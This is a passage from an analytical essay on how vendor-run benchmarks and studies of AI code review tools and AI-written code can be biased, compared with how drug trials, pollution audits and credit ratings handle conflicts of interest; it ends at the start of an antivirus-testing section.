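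Qodo also entered its own tool in two configurations, one tuned for precision and one for recall, while its competitors ran with default settings. Both configurations beat every competitor, so the extra entry didn't decide who won. Jai complained in February 2026 that Qodo hadn't released the answers, but they had apparently become available by May, because GitLab had by then scored its own tool against all 580 issues.

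Entelligence introduces its test as covering 67 "real production bugs", each of which broke something and needed a later fix. The methodology further down describes a different process, in which three models reviewed the pull requests, a fourth kept the problems that at least two of them had raised, and Entelligence's staff checked the result. This may produce a sensible list, but it leaves out any bug that only one of the three models noticed. Those are likely to be the harder bugs, where a better review tool would help most.

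In most of these tests, every pull request contained at least one problem, which makes the tools look more precise than they would be in everyday use. For example, a tool might make one correct and one mistaken comment on each faulty pull request, and one mistaken comment on each clean one. Its precision would be 50% if all the pull requests were faulty, but 17% if there were four clean ones for every faulty one. Atlas reports that the best system on SWR-Bench, an academic benchmark in which half of the 1,000 pull requests are clean, had an F1 of only about 19%. SWR-Bench also differs from the vendors' tests in other ways, so clean pull requests may explain only part of the gap in scores.

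### Graders who know which tool they are grading

Deciding whether a comment describes a listed bug takes judgment, because a tool can point at the right line for the wrong reason or describe the right problem vaguely. A grader who knows which tool wrote a comment can give that tool the benefit of the doubt without meaning to. Greptile graded its test by hand, with each tool's comments in a separate copy of the project, so the grader would have known which tool wrote them. Qodo and Entelligence used model judges and don't mention hiding the tools' names from them.

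DeepSource hid the tools' names from its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but that may not be enough, because some tools have a recognizable style. CodeRabbit's comments carry warning symbols and severity labels, and Bugbot's contain hidden location codes. DeepSource converted the comments into a common format, which should have removed some of these clues. The judge also had relatively little discretion, since a comment had to match one documented vulnerability. Anthropic's Claude Code, which ran on the same model as the judge, placed sixth of eight, so there is no obvious sign of self-preference.

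### What vendors call independent

Greptile's original page called the test "an independent evaluation", although Greptile had chosen the bugs, run the tools and graded the results. Greptile later removed the word "independent" but kept the scores.

A test by an outside firm can also have conflicts of interest. In *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools*, Lewis (2026) tested five products on 60 historical bugs for the analyst firm Signal65 and named CodeRabbit the clear leader. Signal65 produced the study in partnership with another company and discloses that it works for companies named in the study, but the text doesn't identify the partner or the clients.

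| Tool | Critical bugs | All correct findings | Incorrect findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 25 | 93 | 4 | 95.9% |
| Qodo Merge | 22 | 129 | 30 | 81.1% |
| Cursor Bugbot | 18 | 71 | 3 | 95.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 | 74 | 41 | 64.4% |
| Greptile | 9 | 38 | 6 | 86.4% |

CodeRabbit's first place is defensible for a team that hates false alarms, but Qodo found 36 more real bugs and only three fewer critical ones. The grading also helped CodeRabbit. Signal65 counted trivial suggestions as incorrect findings, but it didn't grade the collapsed "nitpick" menu where CodeRabbit puts its most trivial ones, so the 95.9% doesn't cover everything CodeRabbit wrote. If another tool made the same suggestion beside the code, its precision went down. The menu is convenient for users, and Lewis discloses the exclusion.

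### Martian's Code Review Bench

In early 2026 Martian released a benchmark that none of the competing vendors controls. shmulc describes Martian in *Stop “Vibe Merging”* as a maker of model routers, programs that choose an AI model for each request. Butler (2026) reports in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* that Martian says it sells no coding tools and has no stake in which reviewer wins. Martian's conflict of interest is much weaker than a vendor's, but companies that make review tools buy a lot of AI model use, so they could be customers for a router.

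Code Review Bench has two parts. In the offline part, tools review the same 50 pull requests, and a model judge compares their comments with the list of 173 problems. In the online part, Martian checks which of the tools' comments programmers acted on in public pull requests. The online part doesn't need a list of bugs, and the tools can't have memorized the pull requests because Martian keeps using new ones.

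The offline part uses pull requests from Greptile and Augment, both of which it ranks. Greptile doesn't seem to have benefited. CodeAnt AI, another vendor, reproduces a ranking in which Greptile scored 40.6% on F1, behind Augment at 53.8% and a version of Qodo at 64.3%. CodeAnt AI presents these scores under a headline about 200,000 pull requests, although they appear to come from the 50 in the offline part.

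It is also unclear how much control vendors have over their offline entries. GitLab says in one place that Martian's team runs every tool, and in another that vendors run their own tools and submit the output. If the second account is right, vendors could try several configurations and submit the best one.

Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* usefully describes the limits of the online part, although it also recommends Qodo's own benchmark and product. Each tool reviews different projects for different users, so Martian itself says that direct comparisons between tools are unreliable. With hundreds of thousands of pull requests, random error becomes tiny, but a tool with unusually cooperative users will still look better than it is.

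Online precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that match changes the programmer then made. Programmers may ignore a correct warning or accept a harmless suggestion that didn't fix anything. AI agents may also make some of the changes, and an agent that applied every suggestion would make any tool look precise.

Online "recall", the share of the programmer's later fixes that the tool had already suggested, is harder to interpret. Suppose a pull request contains ten bugs. The tool points out three, and the programmer fixes those three and two others. The tool's online recall is three out of five, or 60%, although it found only 30% of the bugs. The measure leaves out the five bugs that nobody noticed, just as Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model didn't count sepsis that nobody had billed for.

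CodeRabbit ignored this distinction in its marketing. *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026) reported an online F1 of 51.2% and the highest recall of any tool, and concluded that CodeRabbit "finds more real bugs than anyone else", which Martian's data can't show. Its F1 lead was also small, since AIgazine gives Greptile's F1 at launch as 50.6%.

Bansal dismissed CodeRabbit's lower offline score, arguing in part that the list of bugs was incomplete, so the judge sometimes counted real findings as false alarms. The criticism is fair, and Entelligence noticed the same problem with its own list. But the tools reviewed the same code only in the offline part.

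Other vendors also claimed first place, using different measures or results from different dates. In February 2026, Baz advertised first place for precision and for F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. Qodo claimed to be the best at finding the hardest bugs. In July, Butler announced that Greptile had the highest online F1, at 60.8%, with the next four tools between 57.5% and 59.4%. CodeRabbit was fifth, even though its F1 had risen by about six points since March. Each claim may be accurate for its date and measure, but a buyer who saw only one would think the benchmark had a clear winner.

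When GitLab ran its own tool repeatedly on Qodo's benchmark, the scores varied by one to two points, so gaps of that size mean little even when the code stays the same. A benchmark would need roughly 2,000 known bugs for a three-point difference in recall to exceed the usual margin of error, if both tools caught about half of them and each reviewed a separate set. A software team can't run a test that large. Qodo and CodeRabbit both recommend trying tools on a team's own pull requests, which is sensible even though both sell such tools. A small trial won't separate the leading tools on recall, but the team will soon find out how many of the comments are worth reading.

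## Studies of AI-written code by sellers of assistants and sellers of safeguards

Companies that sell code review tools also publish studies of the code those tools check. Like sellers of security scanners, they benefit from evidence that AI-written code is bad, while sellers of AI coding assistants have the opposite interest.

Sellers of assistants and sellers of safeguards have each published results that suit them. GitHub, which sells the assistant Copilot, reported in 2024 that developers using it were 53.2% more likely to write code that passed every test. The security company Veracode reported in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) that AI models introduced a security flaw in 45% of its coding tasks. According to CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), AI-written changes had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones.

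Sellers of safeguards would have less code to check if customers stopped using AI, so they have no reason to make it look hopeless. Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal wants developers to have access to the most advanced models, and CodeRabbit calls AI coding tools "powerful accelerators". Both companies benefit most from the conclusion that AI-written code is worth having but needs checking. That conclusion may well be right, but they have a reason to exaggerate how much checking the code needs.

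### GitHub's Copilot trial

GitHub's earlier evidence on code quality was largely about how developers felt. Its *Research* (2023) reported that 85% of developers were more confident in their code when they used Copilot. The 2024 trial was much better designed. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with Copilot or without any AI. The developers wrote part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews, and GitHub ran ten unit tests, short programs that check whether code does what it should. It received valid submissions from 104 developers with Copilot and 98 without.

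Dan Cîmpianu, a Romanian developer, published a critique of the trial that several news sites covered. TechRadar's *Code written by OpenAI and praised by GitHub* reports his complaint that GitHub gave percentage differences without the underlying rates. The complaint is fair, since a 53.2% increase could mean a rise from 4% to 6% or from 40% to 61%. But GitHub reports that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. With groups of this size, a standard test would give that result only if at least a third of the developers without Copilot passed all ten tests. The gap was therefore probably large, at 18 percentage points or more.

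GitHub's original chart combined the developers who passed all the tests with those who didn't, which made it hard to read. KushoAI called it misleading and, in the same passage, recommended its own testing tool. GitHub later replaced the chart, removed an invalid submission and updated the figures. The result remained statistically significant.

About 17% of the recruits are missing from the results, and GitHub doesn't say how many came from each group. The trial understated Copilot's benefit if developers without the tool were more likely to give up, and overstated it if the reverse was true.

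According to Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?*, Cîmpianu also argued that the task was simple and that Copilot's training data probably covered it well. This limits what the trial can show about harder work, but a lot of programming is routine, and Copilot may be useful for such work because its training data covers it well.

The evidence on readability is weaker. GitHub reported "significantly fewer code errors" with Copilot, but it counted problems such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation as errors, and excluded anything that stopped the code from working. A program that always crashed could therefore be counted as having no errors. Submissions written with Copilot averaged 4.63 of these problems, compared with 5.35 for the others.

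The reviewers were 25 developers whose own code had passed all ten tests. Neowin's *GitHub's claims under scrutiny over Copilot's questionable code quality metrics* reports Cîmpianu's view that GitHub should have used outsiders. Not telling the reviewers which submissions involved Copilot answers part of this objection. But if Copilot users were 53.2% more likely to pass, they made up about 62% of those who passed, so most of the reviewers had probably used Copilot on the same task. They may have found code that resembled their own easier to read.

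Even a slight preference of this kind could matter, because the reviewers rated the Copilot code only 2.5% to 4.2% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness. Those figures are from GitHub's table, but its text gives the range as 1–3%. GitHub also says at least ten people reviewed each of the 202 submissions, which would require at least 2,020 reviews, but it reports a total of 1,293.

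Reviewers were 5% more likely to approve code written with Copilot. GitHub's later marketing page, *Quality is key*, gives the figure as "over 10%" for what appears to be the same trial.

Having other developers change the code tests maintainability more directly. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial that did this and found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was easier or harder to build on. GitHub suggested that other studies may have missed an improvement in quality because their developers lacked the time or incentive to work on quality. If so, Copilot may not improve quality much for a team with a tight deadline.

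### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode chose 80 coding tasks with "known potential" for a security weakness and gave them to more than 100 language models. It then used its own product, Veracode Static Analysis, to search the answers for insecure patterns. The newest edition of the study, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026), reports a failure rate of 44%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of the tasks.

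Choosing risky tasks is a sensible way to find where models make mistakes, but it can't show what share of all AI-written code is insecure. Even among risky tasks, the overall pass rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. They passed only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records.

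A test with equal numbers of cryptography and SQL injection tasks would therefore have a failure rate of 15%, while one with equal numbers of cross-site scripting and log injection tasks would have a rate of more than 86%. Veracode could have reported a very different failure rate from the same models and scanner by choosing a different mix of tasks.

Veracode's announcements give no score for human programmers on the same tasks, so the 44% can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Veracode also gave the models no instructions about security and tested them without the coding agents, other tools and human review normally used with AI-written code. It discloses these conditions, which are reasonable for comparing models.

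Veracode has another conflict of interest because it judged the code by the warnings from a scanner it sells. A scanner can miss flaws, and it can flag safe code when another part of the program has already cleaned the input. Veracode didn't report in its announcements how often either error occurred.

The claim that security has "stalled" is based on a rise in the average pass rate from 55% to 56% in a year. But Veracode also reports that coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. If those groups cover all the models, the overall average must be between 51% and 52%. Veracode may have calculated the 56% from the 11 newest models and the other averages from a larger set. Either way, the discrepancy is several times larger than the change over the year.

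The models also differ from one edition to the next. Veracode (2025) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had passed 72% of the tasks, four points more than the 2026 leader. With 80 tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. An average that counts every model equally is also a poor measure of the code people use, since a few popular models write much of it.

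The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) says that AI "ships a security hole in nearly half" of the code it writes, but leaves out the main qualification, that Veracode tested only tasks it had picked for their risks. The "half our code" in the title also comes from Veracode. Its report limits that estimate to organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, but its press release omits this limit.

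*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), an academic paper about detecting vulnerabilities, also cites the 45% figure as evidence of "significant and consistent" vulnerability rates. It credits the finding to Wessling and doesn't mention Veracode in that passage, so a reader wouldn't know that the number came from a company that sells scanners.

### CodeRabbit's 1.7 and the size of a change

CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that didn't. It counted 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one. CodeRabbit classified the issues with its own taxonomy. It presumably also used its own product to review the code, since Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* describes the reviews as automated.

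Unlike Veracode, CodeRabbit measured human code in the same way as AI code. But it had to assume that pull requests without signs of AI were written by humans, and it acknowledges that some may not have been. Any such mislabelling probably made the gap look smaller. If a fifth of the "human" pull requests were really AI-written and had as many issues as the labelled ones, the true human average would be about 5.4 issues, and the ratio of AI to human issues would be 2.0.

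A more serious problem is that CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, and longer changes have more room for mistakes, whoever wrote them. CodeRabbit's summary doesn't include pull request sizes, but a newer study from a competitor, Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), reports them for its own sample. It opens with the claim that AI "writes 1.6× more bugs than humans", based on 22,743 AI pull requests. The median AI pull request in that study changed 275 lines, compared with 107 for human ones.

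| Kodus' findings | AI-written | Human-written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 100 pull requests | 95 | 72 | 1.3 |
| Violations of a team's own rules per 100 pull requests | 95 | 45 | 2.1 |
| All findings per 100 pull requests | 202 | 126 | 1.6 |
| All findings per 100 lines, roughly | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The headline ratio of 1.6 includes every kind of finding. For bugs alone, the ratio is 1.3. Per line of code, AI-written code had fewer findings than human-written code, though these figures are rough because they divide an average by a median. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were also 2.6 times as long as the human ones, its result would reverse when measured per line.

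Counting bugs per line of code isn't always fairer than counting them per pull request. If an AI model takes 200 lines to do what a person does in 100, the extra lines lower its number of bugs per line without making the program any better. Kodus found that programmers later changed the flagged lines for 44% of the bugs in AI pull requests and 33% in human ones. Counting only those bugs raises the ratio of AI to human bugs per pull request to about 1.8. Because reviewers have to read the whole change, a result per pull request is a reasonable measure of their workload, but a poor measure of how carefully AI writes code.

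CodeRabbit used stronger wording in its advertising than in its study. The study counted "issues", and the largest difference was in readability, where AI-written code had more than three times as many as human-written code. But the page offering the full report, *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report*, says that AI-generated code introduces "1.7x more defects", and most programmers wouldn't call a badly named variable a defect. CodeRabbit also gives different figures for security. Its blog post says that security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher, while its press release says that vulnerabilities rose by 1.5 to 2 times. The higher figure may describe one type of flaw.

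CodeRabbit seems to have published only one edition of its study so far, in 2025. The blog post ends by recommending an AI code review tool, specifically CodeRabbit, as a "third-party source of truth".

### Studies by academics

A fairer comparison would have people and AI write the same code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) came close to this in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They collected about 790,000 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) from public projects, had three AI models write each one again from its description, and ran the same scanners on both versions.

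In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked at pull requests that AI agents and people had submitted to public projects. The table also includes a study by Schreiber and Tippe, which *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites. The studies used different scanners, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | What the scanners checked | AI-written code with a security warning | Human-written code with a security warning |
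|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | tasks chosen for their risks | 44% | not given |
| Schreiber and Tippe | files in public projects | 12.1% | not given |
| Improta and colleagues | Python functions | 5.7% to 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Improta and colleagues | Java functions | 6.1% to 19.6% | 3.0% |
| Improta and colleagues | C functions | 6.7% to 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Kraishan | pull requests | 2.9% | 4.6% |

Like Veracode, Improta and colleagues tested raw model output, so human review can't explain why they found much lower rates of insecure code. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. For example, if one function in six offered an opportunity for a security mistake, and a model made a mistake in 44% of those functions, about 7% of all its functions would be insecure.

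Their results support some of the concern about AI. In Python and Java, code from all three models triggered more security warnings than human code, and DeepSeek-Coder's Java code had warnings in more than six times as many functions as the human code. In C, however, the human code had the most high-severity warnings, possibly because the AI versions were only about half as long. The models also worked from a description alone, without seeing the rest of the project, and all three are now old.

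Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and its code triggered security warnings on about a third of them. They had picked those tasks because earlier code for them had triggered many warnings, so this figure has the same limitation as Veracode's 44%.

Kraishan's lower rate for AI comes mostly from OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 59% of the AI pull requests the scanner checked. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a human one. Projects may also give agents easier or more clearly defined work. The study therefore doesn't show that agents write safer code than people. A single figure for "AI code" can also be misleading, because rates differ so much between agents.

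Kraishan also looked for signs that projects had later undone a change. These appeared after 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 11.5% of the human ones and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent. The measure relied on the wording of later commits to the same file, so some of those commits may have undone something else.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-generated code with human code of similar length from the same project. They identified the AI code by programmers' comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and took the human code from before the project's first known use of AI. The AI code had 10.04 warnings per 1,000 lines and the human code had 13.56. Unused variables and unreachable code seem to account for most of that gap. The rate of high-risk warnings was almost identical,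 at 0.51 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

Mao and colleagues studied code that programmers had chosen to keep and may have edited, which could explain why the AI code did better than in tests of raw output. People who label their AI code may also be unusually careful. But the AI code needed more changes over the next 90 days, and slightly more of those changes were fixes.

Mao and colleagues found more high-risk warnings in AI code than in human code for C, and fewer for Python and Java, which is the reverse of what Improta and colleagues found. The two studies used different scanners and models, and only one looked at code that people had accepted. Until someone separates the effects of these differences, neither set of results is a good basis for choosing where to use AI.

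Academics can also publish alarming numbers without comparing AI-written code with human-written code. They have no scanner to sell, but a large number helps a paper get noticed. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found 484,366 issues in about 302,600 AI-written commits, and 22.7% of the issues they tracked remained in the latest version of the code. But 89.3% of all the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. The study's main figures cover only AI-written commits, so they don't show whether people would have left fewer problems.

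### Speed and the missing control group

GitHub's post about the 2024 trial also says that Copilot has helped developers code up to 55% faster. The best-known independent evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates AI companies' models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

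METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both results could have been due to chance. Neither experiment was designed to measure quality, so the differences in speed aren't evidence that the code was better or worse.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the trial said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

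Studies of quality will have the same problem. A trial like GitHub's needs developers willing to work without an assistant, and a study like CodeRabbit's needs recent code written without AI. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by using older human code, but that will become a worse comparison as programming practices change.

### What survives both interests

GitHub's main result is the most credible. Random assignment and automated tests left the company little room to influence it after choosing the task, and the effect was probably large. Copilot likely helped experienced developers write working code for a small, routine job in 2024. The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether it made their code easier to maintain, and no evidence on security.

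Veracode's breakdown by type of weakness is more useful than its overall failure rate. The company benefits from a high overall rate but has no obvious reason to prefer that models fail on cross-site scripting rather than SQL injection. Its scanner may be stricter about some weaknesses than others, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 70 points between the two. A team using raw model output has good reason to check for cross-site scripting first.

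CodeRabbit and Kodus provide reasonable evidence that an AI-written pull request gives reviewers more to deal with. Both companies have the same interest in that result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a seller and an academic would be. Neither study shows that AI makes more mistakes than a person doing the same work, and the academic studies have mixed results.

The companies also tested code at different stages. Veracode examined unchecked model output, GitHub examined code that developers submitted after working with an assistant, and CodeRabbit examined changes submitted to a project. A model could leave a flaw in 44% of risky tasks while the code that programmers accept is about as secure as code they write themselves. None of the studies followed the same code from the model's first draft to the finished product, so they can't show how many of the model's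 flaws people catch.

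## How other industries separate the tester from the tested

Drug companies, polluting factories and banks had reasons to want flattering test results long before AI companies did. Regulators and researchers have tried several ways to prevent biased results, and there is good evidence on how well some of them worked. These methods differ mainly in who pays for the test, who runs it and what stops those people from slanting the results.

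| Arrangement | Who pays | Who runs the test | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | usually the manufacturer | the manufacturer or people it hires | public registration, and a regulator that sees the data |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, as reformed | a central pool | an auditor picked at random | repeat measurements |
| Credit ratings | the company selling the bond | an agency that company chooses | the agency's reputation |
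| Antivirus tests | varies | testing labs | an industry standard |
| US face recognition tests | the government | a government agency | secret test images |

### Drug trials

Drug companies usually test their own drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of clinical trials, and finds that manufacturers test most psychiatric drugs themselves before approval.

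Drug trials tend to favor the company that pays for them, much as some AI code review companies each win their own benchmark. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged that 27 of them (90%) favored the sponsor's drug. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, Eli Lilly's Zyprexa (olanzapine) beat Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone) in all five trials that Lilly funded, but Risperdal won three of the four that Janssen funded.

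Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to see how a sponsor could have biased the results. One way was to give the rival's drug at the wrong dose. By the mid-1990s, research suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no extra benefit. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Several rivals gave too little olanzapine, capping it at 15 mg when its most effective dose was 20 mg. Some trials also counted two drugs as equally good even if one might deliver only a little over 60% of the other's benefit.

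Most of these problems were subtle, and Heres and colleagues say they can't prove that any of them changed a result. They also found that company trials often had better methods than independent ones, which were small, with 9 to 113 patients per group.

The 90% figure is extreme and comes from one class of drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers from across medicine. In its pooled results, company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, for example, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

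The standard checklists for spotting biased studies didn't explain the difference between sponsored studies and others. Sponsored studies did as well on most items and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. An AI company could likewise meet every item on a checklist for good benchmark design and still publish a slanted comparison.

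Sponsored studies might look better simply because companies fund trials of better drugs or choose weaker competitors. Oostrom found that companies do both, and controlled for this by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs with different sponsors. In trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, but there were few such trials.

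Unlike Heres and colleagues, Oostrom found little sign that sponsors got better results because of how they designed their trials. Doses, trial lengths and patients were similar whoever paid, although sponsors could have biased the trials in ways the data didn't record. Unpublished trials seem to matter more. Oostrom estimates that including them would remove between 50% and 90% of the sponsorship effect, depending on strong assumptions about how many there are and what they found.

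Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organizers registered it before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect has been significantly smaller since then, and it also seems to be smaller among registered trials. Other rules and practices changed at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. A 2007 American law also requires companies to report results, but Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half complied and notes that nobody had ever paid a fine.

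The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger tool because companies seeking approval must give it their unfavorable trials too. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA records of antidepressant trials with the journal articles available to doctors. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive. Most of the unfavorable trials were not published, and 11 others were presented as successes.

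Heres and colleagues suggest, as one fix, that the sponsor of a drug trial ask the rival manufacturer what dose of the rival's drug to use. A company that compares AI products could similarly ask each competitor for its recommended settings and publish the answers, at almost no cost. Qodo, by contrast, ran its competitors' code review tools on default settings. Stenstrom and colleagues, the Iterate.ai employees who ranked eleven AI systems, disclose that they didn't consult or notify any of the vendors.

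Trial registration would be harder for AI companies to copy. A company can't easily hide a drug trial, which needs hospitals, patients and approval from an ethics board. But it can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, find out that its product wins, and then register the test as if it hadn't been run. Registration would mean little unless an outsider withheld the questions until the official run. The process would also have to be faster. The median trial in Oostrom's sample took four years from registration to publication, by which time a vendor would have replaced an AI product many times. A company could instead commit to running a standing test on every release and publishing each score.

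A regulator could also demand AI companies' internal test results, as the FDA does with drugs. Guha and colleagues point out that developers have a strong reason to make internal tests accurate because they use them to improve their products. That may change if companies must give the results to a regulator, since they could start designing their internal tests with publication in mind and do their more honest testing informally. The FDA can withhold approval from a company that leaves out a trial, but no regulator has that power over a legal research tool or a code reviewer.

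### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the job. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

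The researchers and the state regulator changed the auditors' incentives at about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

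Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

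Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported honestly where the new rules applied and kept reporting falsely where they didn't. The auditors had therefore known how to measure pollution all along, so training or stricter qualifications would have done little. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all together.

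This is probably the best evidence that separating payment from the choice of evaluator makes evaluators more honest, and most of the arrangement could be applied to AI. An outside body could collect fees from vendors, assign each product to a qualified evaluator at random, and have someone else repeat part of the work. The repeat measurements would be harder to interpret, though. A second pollution reading can show that the first was wrong, but two honest lawyers may disagree about whether an AI tool's answer is correct. In the Stanford study of legal research tools, a second grader disagreed with the first on about one response in seven.

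A checker can catch a biased evaluator by looking at which side their disagreements favor. Suppose someone regrades 40 answers chosen at random from a larger test and disagrees with the original grader on six. If both graders are honest and equally strict, each disagreement is as likely to help the vendor as to hurt it, so all six would favor the vendor only one time in 64. Expert grading is expensive, but regrading 40 answers would take a lawyer a few days at most, which is affordable even if repeating the whole test is not.

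The repeat test also has to use the same product. A factory is still there a month later, but an AI vendor may have changed its model by then. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and that evaluators should review it when a new version comes out. For back-checks to work, vendors would have to keep the tested version available for a while, or evaluators would have to save every answer. Saved answers are enough to check the grading, but not to check whether the evaluator ran the product properly.

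The biggest obstacle to applying Gujarat's system to AI is that the law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, so a plant couldn't decline an assigned auditor it disliked. An AI vendor that doesn't need an evaluation can refuse one from an evaluator it didn't pick.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Since the early 1970s, the company that issues the bond has usually chosen and paid the agency, just as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors before the experiment.

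The two largest credit rating agencies began charging bond issuers for ratings at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) could measure the effect. Between those dates, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain, such as those from issuers likely to pay larger fees. This suggests that the source of payment influenced the ratings, though it doesn't show that the higher ratings were less accurate.

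An issuer can also go rating shopping, getting provisional opinions from several agencies and paying only for the most favorable. Even if every agency were honest, the published ratings would still be too high on average. Similarly, Vals AI's legal benchmark can make products look better than they are when vendors withdraw their low scores.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That alone doesn't prove that fees were to blame, since a collapse in house prices would have forced honest agencies to downgrade securities too.

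Studies of the period disagree about how much of the trouble came from ratings shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which fits the idea that their issuers had picked the most lenient one. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied a type of security that repackages other debt, and found that top-rated securities defaulted more often if both Moody's and S&P had rated them. They concluded that agencies catered to issuers by raising ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor was more generous. If so, issuers didn't need to shop around much.

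More competition among credit rating agencies doesn't seem to make ratings more reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Adding more AI evaluators, as people often propose, could have a similar effect if vendors choose and pay them, because vendors would have more chances to find a lenient one.

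Reputation may protect AI evaluations even less than it protected credit ratings. A bond eventually defaults or gets repaid, so investors can learn over the years which agency to trust. Buyers seldom get to check an AI product's score this way, because the vendor has usually released a new version before they have enough experience to say that the score was wrong. But outsiders can rerun an AI test immediately if the questions are public, which is impossible with a bond.

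Attempts to fix the credit rating system have achieved little. In 2010 Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a scheme in which a board would assign agencies to issuers, much like the random assignment in Gujarat. The SEC studied it but has not adopted it. Another American rule requires the issuers of some complex securities to share their data with agencies they didn't hire, so that those agencies can publish a second opinion. Few agencies have done so, since nobody pays them for it. An AI rule that gave independent testers access to products but no funding would probably have the same result.

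### Antivirus tests

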